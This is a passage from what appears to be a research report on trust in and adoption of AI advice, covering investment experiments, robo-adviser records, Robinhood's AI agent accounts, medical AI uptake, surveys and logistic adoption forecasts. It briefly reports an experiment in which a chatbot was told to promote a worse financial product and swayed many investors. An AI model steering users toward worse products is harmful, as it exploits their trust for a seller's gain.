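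Merkle concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, so ChatGPT's advantage may come from the advice itself as well as from its source. That advantage shrank when participants could see how their investments were doing along the way, and Merkle suggests that these results distracted them from the quality of the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people lost confidence in a model after watching it perform.

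Other studies confirm that people initially prefer humans. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans S&P 500 forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both. Participants preferred the human forecasts, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts than others did. People have little to judge in a forecast except its source, whereas Merkle's participants had a recommendation to consider.

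Participants in another study consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*. But they also had a reason to avoid humans, because admitting an embarrassing mistake to a knowledgeable person risks disapproval. Someone with credit card debt or a bad investment might tell a chatbot more than a human adviser, and get better advice as a result.

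If Merkle's finding holds outside experiments, surveys that ask people which adviser they would choose will underestimate how much AI advice influences them once they see it. Companies can avoid customers' initial reluctance by putting a chatbot inside an app they already use, so that nobody has to choose an AI adviser.

### What participants knew about the adviser's record

In all four designs, many people followed the AI's advice, but few had any evidence that the AI was good at giving it.

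| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI's performance |
|---|---|
| Choi, Kim and colleagues | Nothing, though they saw the past returns of the eleven products |
| Greubel and colleagues | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues, in the bank | It had identified 70% of defaulting borrowers in tests (both groups that knew about the AI) |
| Yang and colleagues, online | The adviser was right about 70% of the time (both groups) |
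| Merkle | Some participants saw interim results of their investments |

A track record was therefore not necessary to influence people. GPT-5 mini had none, yet the share of investors who chose the better provider differed by 53 percentage points depending on which provider the researchers had told it to promote. In the German bank, customers in both AI groups read the same accuracy figure, so the figure cannot explain why they followed the banker more. People in these experiments responded to the content of the recommendation, the chatbot's skill at arguing for it, and the presence of a banker.

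None of these experiments compared an AI with a good track record to an otherwise identical one with a poor record, so they do not rule out that a track record would make a difference. Merkle's interim results come closest, but a few investment outcomes depend more on luck than on the adviser's skill. Earlier experiments with forecasting algorithms did vary information about past performance, with mixed results.

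The size of the AI's advantage may also matter. Yang and colleagues point to earlier research in which more accurate AI earned more trust, and suggest that a banker's involvement could become less important as AI improves. Their own AI was about as accurate as the bankers, so customers gave up almost no accuracy by preferring the human. Nobody in these experiments had to choose between a familiar banker and a far more accurate AI.

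## Uptake of robo-advisers, AI funds and medical AI

The records of companies that sell automated advice can show whether people will move their savings to an automated adviser and leave them there, which experiments cannot do because they last only minutes or weeks. Robo-advisers have the longest records, since the two best-known American start-ups, Betterment and Wealthfront, opened in 2010 and 2011.

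### Robo-advisers against the early forecasts

In 2016 the consulting firm Deloitte expected robo-advisers to manage more than $10 trillion within a decade, according to *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025). The decade is over, and the industry is far smaller. The robo-adviser Wealthfront held about $88 billion for its customers in mid-2025, roughly half of it in cash accounts, according to the prospectus for its share sale. That total is less than 1% of Deloitte's forecast for the industry.

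Several large firms have left the business. JPMorgan Chase closed its robo-adviser in 2024, and Goldman Sachs transferred its robo-adviser customers to Betterment the same year. Ellevest, an investment company aimed at women, did the same in 2025.

Newer services have attracted many customers but little money. Robinhood (2025) reported that its robo-adviser, Robinhood Strategies, which opened in March 2025, managed over $1 billion for over 180,000 customers by the end of October, or about $5,600 per customer. At 0.25% a year, a typical robo-adviser fee, an account of that size brings in about $14 a year, which leaves little to spend on attracting new customers.

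Hybrid services grew faster than fully automated ones. According to Quartz's *Financial robo advisors are finding that a little human touch*, Vanguard's hybrid service had by far the most assets in the industry's early years, and most of the money came from people who were already Vanguard customers. Betterment began as a purely digital service and later added human advisers to its premium plans. Wealthfront stayed fully automated, betting that millennials would rather use an app than talk to an adviser.

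The people who put the most money into automated advice were older than millennials. In Greig and colleagues' data from Vanguard's service, the average client was 64 and had been with Vanguard for almost 14 years. Clients had an average of $758,000 in the service and a median of $479,000. The 54,744 clients in the sample had about $42 billion in total, almost half of what Wealthfront held after fourteen years in business.

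These clients already knew and trusted the company, and they did not have to open an account elsewhere. They could also talk to a person. Yang and colleagues note that Vanguard uses access to human experts to set itself apart from Wealthfront, and that European law also favors human involvement. The EU's data protection rules promote human intervention in automated services, and its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

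### What clients of robo-advisers gain

Greig and colleagues describe clients' portfolios in the month before they joined the Vanguard service and a year after joining. The two samples overlap but are not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

| Average client | Month before joining | A year after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutual fund money in index funds | 44% | 83% |
| Expense ratio of funds | 0.21% | 0.09% |
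| Share of portfolio in cash | 23% | 2% |
| Share of portfolio in individual stocks | 5% | 1% |

Within a year, the algorithm moved most of its clients' money into index funds, a change many investors had not made in decades. But the service cost about 0.3% a year. A client with $500,000 had been paying about $1,050 a year in fund fees, and now paid about $450 in fund fees and $1,500 for the service. Total costs went up, so price alone cannot explain why these people joined.

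The clients did earn about 2.5 percentage points a year more after fees than Vanguard customers who managed their own money. Much of that gap may reflect the rising market of those years, when anyone who moved a fifth of their savings out of cash would have gained. Clients also chose to join, so they may have differed from the other customers in ways that can't be seen in the returns.

Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus studied a large American hybrid service in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They found that clients earned better returns for the risk they took, mainly because they took less risk. Gains were largest for people who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash, traded heavily or owned expensive active funds.

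The people who would gain most from a robo-adviser do not always adopt one. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage offered to its customers. Adopters already had more money, traded more and had better risk-adjusted results than non-adopters. Adopters who had owned fewer than five stocks became better diversified and earned more. Those who had owned more than ten traded more afterwards without improving their performance. The tool reduced, but did not eliminate, some common mistakes among all adopters, such as selling winning shares too early and chasing trends.

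In a 2024 article in the same journal as Rossi and Utkus's, Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski studied a large American robo-adviser that cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500. More middle-class households joined after the cut, but not more poor ones, and the new clients gained moderately. The service performed no better than before, so the growth came from wider access.

Robo-advisers can also leave the final decision to the client. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière) studied French workplace savings plans in which a robo-adviser proposed a portfolio and sent an alert whenever the saver's holdings drifted too far from it. Savers who signed up paid more attention to their accounts, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns. The German brokerage's customers, who got no reminders, mostly ignored the advice.

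### How Vanguard's clients came to have different advisers

The Vanguard records also provide the best field evidence on why people leave an automated adviser. Greig and colleagues followed about 50,000 clients between January 2014 and March 2018. Fiona Greig works at Vanguard, which supplied the data.

An algorithm chose and managed each client's portfolio. A human adviser explained the plan, held regular meetings and helped with matters such as taxes and debt. New clients got whichever adviser was free for a first call and had room for more clients, so the matching was largely random.

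The researchers rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed with the service, leaving out the client being studied. Otherwise a client who quit would have lowered the adviser's rating and then counted as evidence that low-rated advisers lose clients. They split the advisers at the median into those who kept more clients and those who kept fewer.

Before joining, clients in the two groups had similar portfolios and past returns. Those whose advisers kept more clients were about a year younger on average, and 58% were men, compared with 62% in the other group. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The researchers also found that advisers had virtually no effect on the portfolios, so returns do not explain why some advisers' clients quit more often than others'.

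### Dislike, pessimism and uncertainty

The first version of the study, a draft from April 2023, set out to explain algorithm aversion. It split the aversion into three parts:

- ongoing dislike, a discomfort with the automated service that lasts as long as the client stays
- pessimism, or expecting the algorithm to do worse than it really does
- uncertainty, or having little confidence in one's own expectation, whether high or low.

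Uncertainty matters because of how people learn. In the model, clients start with a belief about how much better the service will do than they would on their own, and revise it after each result:

new belief = old belief + weight × (result − old belief)

The weight depends on how reliable the client considers the result compared with the old belief. If precision means one divided by the variance, so that a reliable estimate has high precision, then

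weight = precision of the result / (precision of the old belief + precision of the result)

Suppose a client expects an advantage of 1% and the service delivers −10%. A client who gives this result a weight of 0.5 will then expect 1 + 0.5 × (−11) = −4.5% and think the service is terrible. A client who gives it a weight of 0.1 will expect −0.1% and think the service is about average.

Clients quit when the returns they expect fall below some threshold. That threshold is slightly lower for someone who enjoys the service, perhaps because it saves them work, and higher for someone who dislikes it. Each part of aversion is enough on its own to make a client leave after the same −10% result.

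| Client | Old belief | Weight | New belief | Quits below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable and confident | 1% | 0.1 | −0.1% | −1% | Stays |
| Uncertain | 1% | 0.5 | −4.5% | −1% | Quits |
| Pessimistic | −0.5% | 0.1 | −1.45% | −1% | Quits |
| Dislikes the service | 1% | 0.1 | −0.1% | 0.5% | Quits |

The full model adds randomness, because people also leave for reasons such as needing the money. It also lets clients look ahead. An uncertain client has some reason to wait after a bad result, since the next few results may be better and quitting is final.

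### What good human advisers changed

Few clients quit the service. After three years, 90.6% of clients whose advisers had higher retention rates remained, compared with 86.8% of the others. The 2025 version of the study gives monthly quitting rates by adviser and by portfolio performance.

| Monthly quitting rate | After a gain last month | After a loss last month | Ahead since joining | Behind since joining |
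|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who kept fewer clients | 0.45% | 0.58% | 0.44% | 0.62% |
| Advisers who kept more clients | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.33% | 0.43% |

After a month of gains, clients of the better advisers were about 23% less likely to quit, the same figure as in the 2023 draft. After a month of losses, they were about 40% less likely to quit, because a bad month hardly affected them. "Better" here means only that an adviser keeps clients, which benefits Vanguard whether or not it benefits the client.

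Losing money overall since joining raised quitting by about 30% among clients of the better advisers and by about 40% among clients of the others. Clients therefore respond to performance, but not strongly. Even among clients with a weaker adviser and an overall loss, the group most likely to leave, about 93% would stay another year at the monthly rate in the table. Inertia keeps savers with an algorithm, as it kept them in lagging active funds.

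The better advisers seem to have succeeded by getting in touch early. They spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, and the difference came from meetings that the adviser scheduled. When markets fell, clients of the weaker advisers spent more time talking to them, but by then many had lost confidence. These clients also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401, apparently looking for explanations.

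Vanguard asked departing clients why they were leaving, and more than 95% answered. The most common reason, given by 29%, was that they wanted to manage their own money. Another 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of the weaker advisers gave these reasons more often, while clients of the better advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. Those who left a weaker adviser were 50% more likely to stay at Vanguard and invest for themselves, so they had lost faith in the service rather than the company.

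### Which kind of aversion matters most

The 2023 draft used the size of clients' reactions to measure uncertainty. A fall in the market raised the yearly quitting rate by 1.6 percentage points among clients of the weaker advisers, but by only 0.2 points among clients of the better ones. By that measure, the better advisers removed about 90% of the uncertainty.

Dislike and pessimism are harder to tell apart, since both make people more likely to quit when markets are calm. But pessimism should fade as clients see real results, while dislike may not. In the draft, the researchers therefore looked at clients who had been with the service longer. Good advisers reduced quitting among these clients by 21%, nearly as much as the 23% for all clients, so the researchers concluded that dislike mattered more than pessimism.

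That argument depends on long-standing clients having finished learning, and the evidence for this has weakened. In the 2023 draft, they hardly reacted to market falls. In the 2025 version, which measures reactions to clients' own returns, long-standing clients with weaker advisers reacted about as strongly as newer clients did. The 2025 version also assumes that all clients start with accurate expectations, so it does not estimate pessimism. It estimates only how confident clients are in those expectations and how much they value the service for reasons other than returns.

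A good adviser had a large effect on clients' confidence. Clients of the better advisers behaved as though they had already seen about 20 years of the service's returns on the day they joined, compared with about 12 years for clients of the other advisers. These estimates imply that clients in both groups give their first month of returns a weight of less than 0.01, far below the weights in the worked example. People who learn this slowly will not abandon an adviser over one bad month, but they will also be slow to recognize a better one.

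Confidence was worth little to the clients, however. The researchers estimated that moving from a weaker adviser to a better one was worth as much to a client as a one-time gift of 9.6% of their savings. The extra confidence alone would be worth about 0.4%, and the extra ongoing benefit alone about 8.9%. That ongoing benefit was worth the same as an additional return of 0.3 percentage points a year, which equals the fee.

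The later version also found no net dislike of the service. The estimates imply that clients valued being enrolled as much as an extra return of nearly 5% a year, whichever kind of adviser they had. That seems far too high for some tax advice and a few meetings. The figure is high largely because clients seldom quit, and the model attributes their staying to something they enjoy. A client who has forgotten about the account looks the same in these data as one who loves the service. The researchers suggest that clients may instead act as if they expect higher returns than the service has delivered.

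This may be why the title changed from *Algorithm Aversion* to one about human advice. Human advisers were randomly assigned, so the evidence that they affect who stays is strong, but conclusions about what clients think depend on the model. Everyone in the sample had a human adviser and had agreed to let an algorithm manage their money, so the study cannot show how many would have stayed without a human adviser, or how many people avoided the service from the start. The study period also included no market fall as severe as the one in 2008.

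The results are encouraging for Gennaioli and colleagues' theory of trust, because a person with no influence on the portfolio still affected whether clients kept it, particularly after losses. A chatbot could also call clients before markets fall and explain how the portfolio works, but nobody has yet shown that clients would find it as reassuring as a person.

### Funds that use AI to invest

Robo-advisers mostly buy index funds, so their clients are not betting that an algorithm can beat the market. Few investors have made that bet by buying funds whose managers let AI choose the investments. The oldest exchange-traded fund of this kind, the AI Powered Equity ETF, never held more than a few hundred million dollars in its first eight years.

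That fund also trailed the S&P 500, so it may be small because investors responded to its performance, because they had never heard of it, or because they disliked the idea of a computer picking stocks. An AI-run fund with a long record of beating the market would be a better test, but none exists yet.

Far more money has gone into funds that have "artificial intelligence" in their names because they own shares in AI companies. Some of these funds hold billions of dollars. Most of them copy an index, so their inflows reflect optimism about the companies and don't show whether investors trust AI to make decisions.

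Some firms evidently believed that claiming to use AI would attract clients. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Clients have little way of checking whether an adviser uses AI.

### Accounts that let AI agents trade

Robinhood's agentic accounts, which opened in late May 2026 and let a customer's AI agent place trades, are the most recent record of people handing money to AI. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. By September 29, over 150,000 customers had opened one, according to Robinhood's announcement of its ready-made agents.

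That is rapid growth from nothing, but it is only about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. By comparison, 5 million people subscribe to Robinhood Gold, its paid membership plan, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's October earnings call.

Growth also seems to have slowed. Customers opened about 12,000 accounts a week in the first six weeks and about 7,000 a week over the rest of the summer. Robinhood Strategies added about 6,000 customers a week in its first seven months. The most eager customers probably signed up first, as they often do with new products. But these figures predate the ready-made agent, and the history of index funds suggests that easier access can matter more than better returns.

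Agents used Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day in September, or about 200 times per account. Most of these uses cannot have been trades by a careful investor, and many were probably requests for prices or other data. The figure doesn't measure how much money customers gave the agents.

Customers signed up within weeks of the launch, before anyone could know how the agents would perform. In the earlier live contests and trials, most AI traders had lost money or trailed the market. Robinhood nevertheless appeals to performance in its marketing. Its vice president of product management, Abhishek Fatehpuria, said that "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood".

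According to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Robinhood takes a more modest legal position, comparing an agent's suggestions to what a user might hear online or from a friend. 卜 adds that nobody yet knows how many ordinary investors will want to give a machine full control.

Low prices may attract some customers at first. One of the OpenAI models is free until the end of 2026, and the optional data services come with a free month. After that, most of the data services cost between $5 and $10 a month, and one for options traders costs $30. On an account of $5,600, the average at Robinhood Strategies, a $10 subscription costs about 2.1% a year. The asset-weighted average fee for active funds is 0.57%, so customers with small accounts could end up paying more for AI than they paid a fund manager. An agent would have to beat the market by a wide margin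 to cover the subscription.

### Approved medical AI that few doctors billed for

Medical AI did not come into use quickly after approval, even though medicine should be more receptive to AI advice, partly because regulators review devices before they go on sale. In a 2024 *NEJM AI* article, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created for medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved more than 500 AI medical devices.

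Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease that can cause blindness), had more than 10,000 claims. Several codes had few claims or none. Doctors were more likely to use AI in cities, in richer areas and near academic medical centers.

The insurance claims understate total use because most approved devices had no billing code. A hospital that pays a yearly subscription for software that reads scans, for example, does not bill an insurer each time it uses the software. The data also end before most doctors had tried a chatbot. Even so, the low counts for devices that did have a code show that approval and a billing code were not enough for wide use.

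Hospitals report much wider use of software that predicts risks, such as the risk that a patient will deteriorate. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. These models came with a system staff already used, much as Vanguard's algorithm reached people who were already Vanguard customers.

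Patients rarely choose the software their hospital runs. The hospital chooses it, and has the data and staff to compare a model's predictions with its patients' outcomes. According to Nong and colleagues, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data.

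## Surveys of who uses and trusts AI advice

The most common use of AI advice is probably to ask a chatbot a question about money and then decide alone. Surveys cover this use, which insurance claims and company accounts miss, but their estimates range from about one in seven of all adults to four in five of the less experienced young investors.

### Why estimates of use differ so widely

Two 2026 surveys for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found very different rates of AI use. In April, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, and 16% said they currently used an AI tool for at least one of several money tasks, such as budgeting, reviewing investments or completing a tax return. In July, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or might buy some. Four in five of the less experienced investors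 had used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

The second group was younger and already interested in investing. The question was also easier to say yes to, since a person who had once asked ChatGPT what a share is would count. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports that 55% of 1,000 British adults had used an AI platform for "financial guidance" at any time in the past year, and the breadth of that question probably explains much of the figure too.

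Some figures look higher than they are because readers lose track of who is being counted. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp), which reports on a Gallup survey done with the brokerage Edward Jones, found that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Only three-quarters of adults had sought any, so AI users were about 13% or 14% of all adults. But InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones' David Chubak* (2026) gives the 18% as a share of all adults.

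Wealthy investors report much more use. HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) covers people in ten markets with at least $100,000 to invest. Across those markets, 73% used AI for finance and investment, compared with 57% in the United States. Escalent (2025), a market research firm, found that 37% of affluent investors used AI-powered investing tools. Almazora (2026) reports in *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* that about a third of investors at Vanguard had used AI for help with their finances.

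The robo-adviser Betterment ran two surveys of American investors in 2026 that produced very different numbers. In the first, 12% used digital tools for financial decision-making (PLANADVISER, *Investors Prioritize Their Own Research for Financial Decisions, but Still Seek Advice*). In the second, which covered only people with a human adviser, 75% used AI "at least occasionally" for financial queries (Karlson, 2026, *Clients are already using AI to research finances*).

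The table adds four more surveys:

- EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026)
- a TD Bank survey described in EMARKETER's *Gen Zers use AI, but do they trust it for banking?* (2026)
- a study by KPMG for SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, described by Randall (2026), in *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices*
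- a poll on health advice by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization.

| Survey | Respondents and date | What counted as use | Used AI | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Edward Jones, in Kemp | 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, March–April 2026 | Sought financial guidance from AI in the past year | 18% of guidance-seekers | 3% have a great deal of confidence, about 30% at least some |
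| FCA, general public | 5,026 UK adults, April 2026 | Currently uses AI for a personal finance task | 16% | 26% call it reliable for financial information or advice |
| FCA, young investors | 666 UK adults aged 18–40, July 2026 | Has used AI for help with investing | 80% of the less experienced | 56% trust AI tools |
| Vanguard, in Almazora | 6,686 Vanguard investors, June 2026 | Has used AI for personal finance, investing or retirement planning | About 33% | 2% to 6% have high trust, depending on age |
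| HSBC | 9,993 affluent investors, January–February 2026 | Uses AI for finance and investment | 73% | 12% call it the biggest influence on their last investment decision |
| EY | Over 18,000 people in 23 countries, published April 2026 | Used AI to support savings and investment decisions in the past six months | 49% | – |
| TD Bank, in EMARKETER | US adults, 2026 | Used AI to help make financial decisions | 55% | 18% would trust it to make recommendations independently |
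| SIFMA and KPMG, in Randall | 2,123 US investors with at least $100,000, published October 2026 | – | – | 10% of Gen Z trust it as their primary source of investment advice |
| Escalent | 5,038 affluent investors, 2025 | Uses AI-powered investing tools | 37% | – |
| KFF, health | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% | 69% of those who used it for physical health, 18% of those who did not |

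The Gallup and KFF samples represent the American public best because both organizations recruit respondents mainly at random. Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for Gallup. The figures above 50% for financial advice describe investors or include any use over a long period.

### Trust in AI for some tasks but not others

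Survey respondents trust AI more for some tasks than for others. In the FCA survey of the general public, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly and 53% to give useful guidance, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. In TD Bank's survey, according to EMARKETER, 62% trusted AI at least somewhat to provide honest and reliable information, over three times the share who would let it make financial recommendations independently.

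Of the Vanguard investors who had used AI, 37% said it had given them incorrect or misleading information, 44% could not tell, and only 19% were confident that the information was sound. Yet roughly half or more of users relied on it to get started on a topic, learn a concept or test an idea. Mistakes do less harm in those uses than in choosing where to invest a pension.

Confidence in a source is also a poor predictor of whether people use it. In Gallup's survey, 79% of American adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, but only 32% of guidance-seekers, or about 24% of adults, had used one in the past year. More than three adults had confidence in advisers for each one who used them, compared with about two for AI. The most common source was people's own internet research, used by 73% of guidance-seekers.

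Cost and access probably explain much of this. Among people who sought guidance, 55% of baby boomers had used an adviser and 7% had used AI, compared with 14% and about a quarter of Gen Z adults (those born from the late 1990s on). People under financial stress were somewhat more likely to use AI than those whose finances supported the life they wanted (21% versus 15%), and far less likely to use an adviser (14% versus 60%). Many AI users may therefore be people whom human advisers were not serving anyway.

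The FCA asked people what would make them more likely to use AI for managing money and let them choose up to three answers. The most common answer was clear rules to protect them, at 32%, just ahead of a proven record of accuracy and reliability, at 30%. Fewer people, 21%, chose saving a significant amount of money, and 24% chose none of the options. Vanguard's investors most often said they used AI because it was free, they were curious about it, or it was available at any hour.

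### Comfort with letting AI act

Yonder also described to each respondent an AI service in one of five areas of finance. Respondents first read about an AI that only made recommendations, then one that acted after asking permission each time, and finally one that acted alone within rules the customer had set. The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version, for all five areas together and for three of them individually.

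| Area | Recommends only | Acts with permission | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The service loses few potential users if it asks permission each time, and more if it acts alone. Only 4% of respondents would "definitely" use the version that acts alone. They saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have made the last one seem more extreme than it would have on its own.

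Vanguard's investors were more reluctant. In each age group, 80% to 85% were uncomfortable with AI taking action for them, and even among younger investors only 4% used it to make decisions on their behalf. Similarly, only a small share of Robinhood's customers had opened accounts for AI agents.

The reasons for using AI also shift as it gets more control. Yonder estimated how closely each perceived benefit was linked to willingness to use the service. Saving time had the strongest link for the two versions that left the customer in charge. For the version that acted alone, feeling less stressed about money had the strongest link, followed by a lower chance of mistakes and a lower risk of fraud. This fits Gennaioli and colleagues' theory that clients pay for reassurance. The evidence is weak, though, because the links were fairly similar in strength across the eight benefits, and willing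 respondents may have rated everything about the service more highly.

Some people are comfortable with AI advice because they wrongly believe they are protected. Only 40% of the British public knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that does not exist, and 44% of the young investors in the FCA's July survey thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated. If such users learned otherwise from a scandal, their trust could fall quickly, as trust in honest advisers did after the Madoff fraud.

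### Whether AI sends people to human advisers

Several companies report that AI makes people want human advice more. In Vanguard's survey, 32% of investors said AI had made them value human advice more, and 2.9% said less. Among clients with a Vanguard adviser, the figures were 41% and 2%. About three times as many investors used AI to prepare for or review a meeting with a professional as used it to replace one. *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z* (Randall, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from the insurer New York Life.

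All of these companies sell human advice, as do Edward Jones, HSBC and many of SIFMA's members. Edward Jones's head of wealth management called the low trust in AI good news for advisers. Betterment has a different interest, because it sells automated investing and also serves human advisers. The FCA and KFF sell neither human advice nor automated investing.

A company's commercial interest can influence which survey figures it emphasizes, even if the figures are accurate. HSBC emphasized that only 12% of its respondents called AI the biggest influence on their last investment decision, compared with 37% who named financial professionals and institutions. In the same survey, 32% said AI was a source of their last investment idea, a large share for tools that few people had used four years earlier.

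Vanguard's result is also subject to selection bias. The sample did not include anyone who had already left Vanguard to invest with an AI's help, and the advised clients were by definition people who had kept their advisers. Respondents may also say that human advice has become more valuable without being willing to pay for it.

The FCA's figures give less support to the idea that AI leads people to human advisers. Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 13% to 21%, depending on the product, then spoke to a person at a financial firm. Between 62% and 80% compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion.

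About four in ten AI users in Vanguard's survey rated chatbots better than human advisers at avoiding conflicts of interest and giving unbiased guidance. Field studies of advisers paid by commission partly support that view. But a company can instruct its chatbot to promote a worse product, as Greubel and colleagues did, and most users would have no way to tell.

### Rising use and flatter trust

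Surveys that repeat a question are better evidence of change than comparisons between different sponsors' surveys. Escalent found that the share of affluent investors using AI investing tools rose from 30% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. Adoption in 2025 was 78% among Gen Z and 7% among the oldest baby boomers. Betterment's measure of trust in AI barely changed, from 29% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, according to PLANADVISER.

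The SIFMA and KPMG study found that the share of Gen Z investors who trusted AI as their primary source of investment advice fell from 20% to 10% in a year, while the share of all investors who trusted financial advisers most rose from 50% to 52%. The first wave included 2,001 investors (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). The Gen Z drop would be statistically significant by the usual test only if each wave included at least about 100 people from Gen Z, and young people with $100,000 to invest are rare. The question was also about a *primary* source, so someone who began to use AI alongside an adviser would count as a loss for AI.

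In TD Bank's survey, the share of adults using AI to help with financial decisions rose from 10% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. This is by far the largest change in any repeated survey here, so a different question or sample may explain part of it.

### Health advice and the limits of self-reports

Americans ask AI about their health more than about their money. In KFF's poll, 32% had asked it about their health in the past year, more than twice the share of all adults that Gallup found using it for financial guidance. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

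People who used AI for health advice seldom did so mainly because they thought it was more accurate. Among these users, 65% said a major reason was getting quick or immediate information, and 18% said a major reason was that AI was as reliable as a health care provider. AI mostly supplemented doctors, as 58% of those who asked about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

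Trust is much higher among users than non-users (69% against 18%). This could be because using AI builds trust or because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Uptake could speed up as more people try AI if experience builds trust, but the remaining non-users will be harder to win over if trust has to come first.

People can also be wrong about what AI has done for them. In HSBC's survey, 90% of investors believed AI tools had influenced their returns over the past year, and on average they credited AI with a third of those returns. Returns vary so much by chance that hardly any investor could know AI's effect after one year. Stated preferences can mislead too, as Merkle's experiments with ChatGPT showed.

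Respondents may not know that they have used AI. KFF notes that many search engines now include AI-generated summaries in their results, so some of the 73% of guidance-seekers who told Gallup they did their own internet research had probably read AI advice without counting it as AI use.

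## Forecasts of uptake and displacement

Surveys show roughly how many people use AI advice now, but a forecast also needs a growth rate. The rate at which index funds spread could serve as an estimate, but only if adopting an AI adviser is like buying an index fund.

### Where the comparison with index funds holds

Habit slowed the move to index funds and will probably slow the move to AI advisers. In June 2026, fifty years after the first index fund opened to the public, Americans still had $18.83 trillion in active funds, according to the Investment Company Institute. People also seldom leave a human adviser, and many want a person they can trust with their money. Brokers' commissions also held index funds back, and a company could likewise have its chatbot steer customers toward the products that earn it more.

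Chatbots have advantages that index funds lacked. Anyone can try a basic one for free, without selling investments or paying tax on a gain. A chatbot can answer a nervous beginner's questions, and people who have no broker can use it. Chatbots also tend to recommend index funds, as GPT-5.2 did in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, so they could speed up the move out of active funds even if nobody lets them manage money.

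AI advisers are already widely used. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other money matters. ChatGPT was three and a half years old at the time. By comparison, index funds held 1% of the money in US stock mutual funds eight years after the first one opened.

Most of these advantages apply to asking for advice. Habit, trust and sellers' incentives matter more when people decide who controls their savings, so the index fund record is a better guide to whether people will let AI manage their money than to whether they will ask it for advice.

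The shift from active to index funds is a poor guide to the future of human advisers. *Who Should Worry About AI More* (Rekenthaler, 2023) points out that index funds did not harm advisers. Advisers who charged clients directly could recommend index funds and keep their own fee, while fund managers lost the business. A chatbot, unlike an index fund, can do part of the adviser's own job.

### How long delegation could take

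New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to be won over. The logistic curve describes this pattern by assuming that the odds of adoption grow at a constant rate. If *s* is the share of people who have adopted a product, the odds are *s* / (1 − *s*). A share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a share of 50% means even odds. If *k* is the yearly growth rate,

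ln(odds after *t* years) = ln(odds now) + *k* × *t*

If index funds had taken 24 years to go from 10% to 50% of fund assets, their odds would have risen ninefold, at an annual rate of *k* = ln 9 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.092. If 4% of investors now delegate to AI, the odds are 1 to 24, and at the same rate half would delegate after ln 24 ÷ 0.092 ≈ 35 years. The 4% is the share of younger Vanguard investors who said they used AI to make decisions for them, so it is probably too high for the general public.

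The recorded dates give a slightly faster rate. In Anadu and colleagues' figures, the passive share rose from 3% in 1995 to 14% in 2005, which implies that it reached 10% around 2003. It passed 50% around New Year 2024, about 21 years later. That makes *k* about 0.105 and the wait for delegation about 30 years. The Investment Company Institute's figures for 2010 to 2025 give nearly the same rate, and *k* stayed between 0.097 and 0.108 in each five-year period, so the curve fits those years well.

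Surveys that asked about AI use more than once suggest a much faster rate.

| Record | Change in share | *k* | Years from 4% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| US index funds, 1995–2005 | 3% to 14% | 0.17 | 19 |
| US index funds, 2010–2025 | 19% to 52% | 0.10 | 31 |
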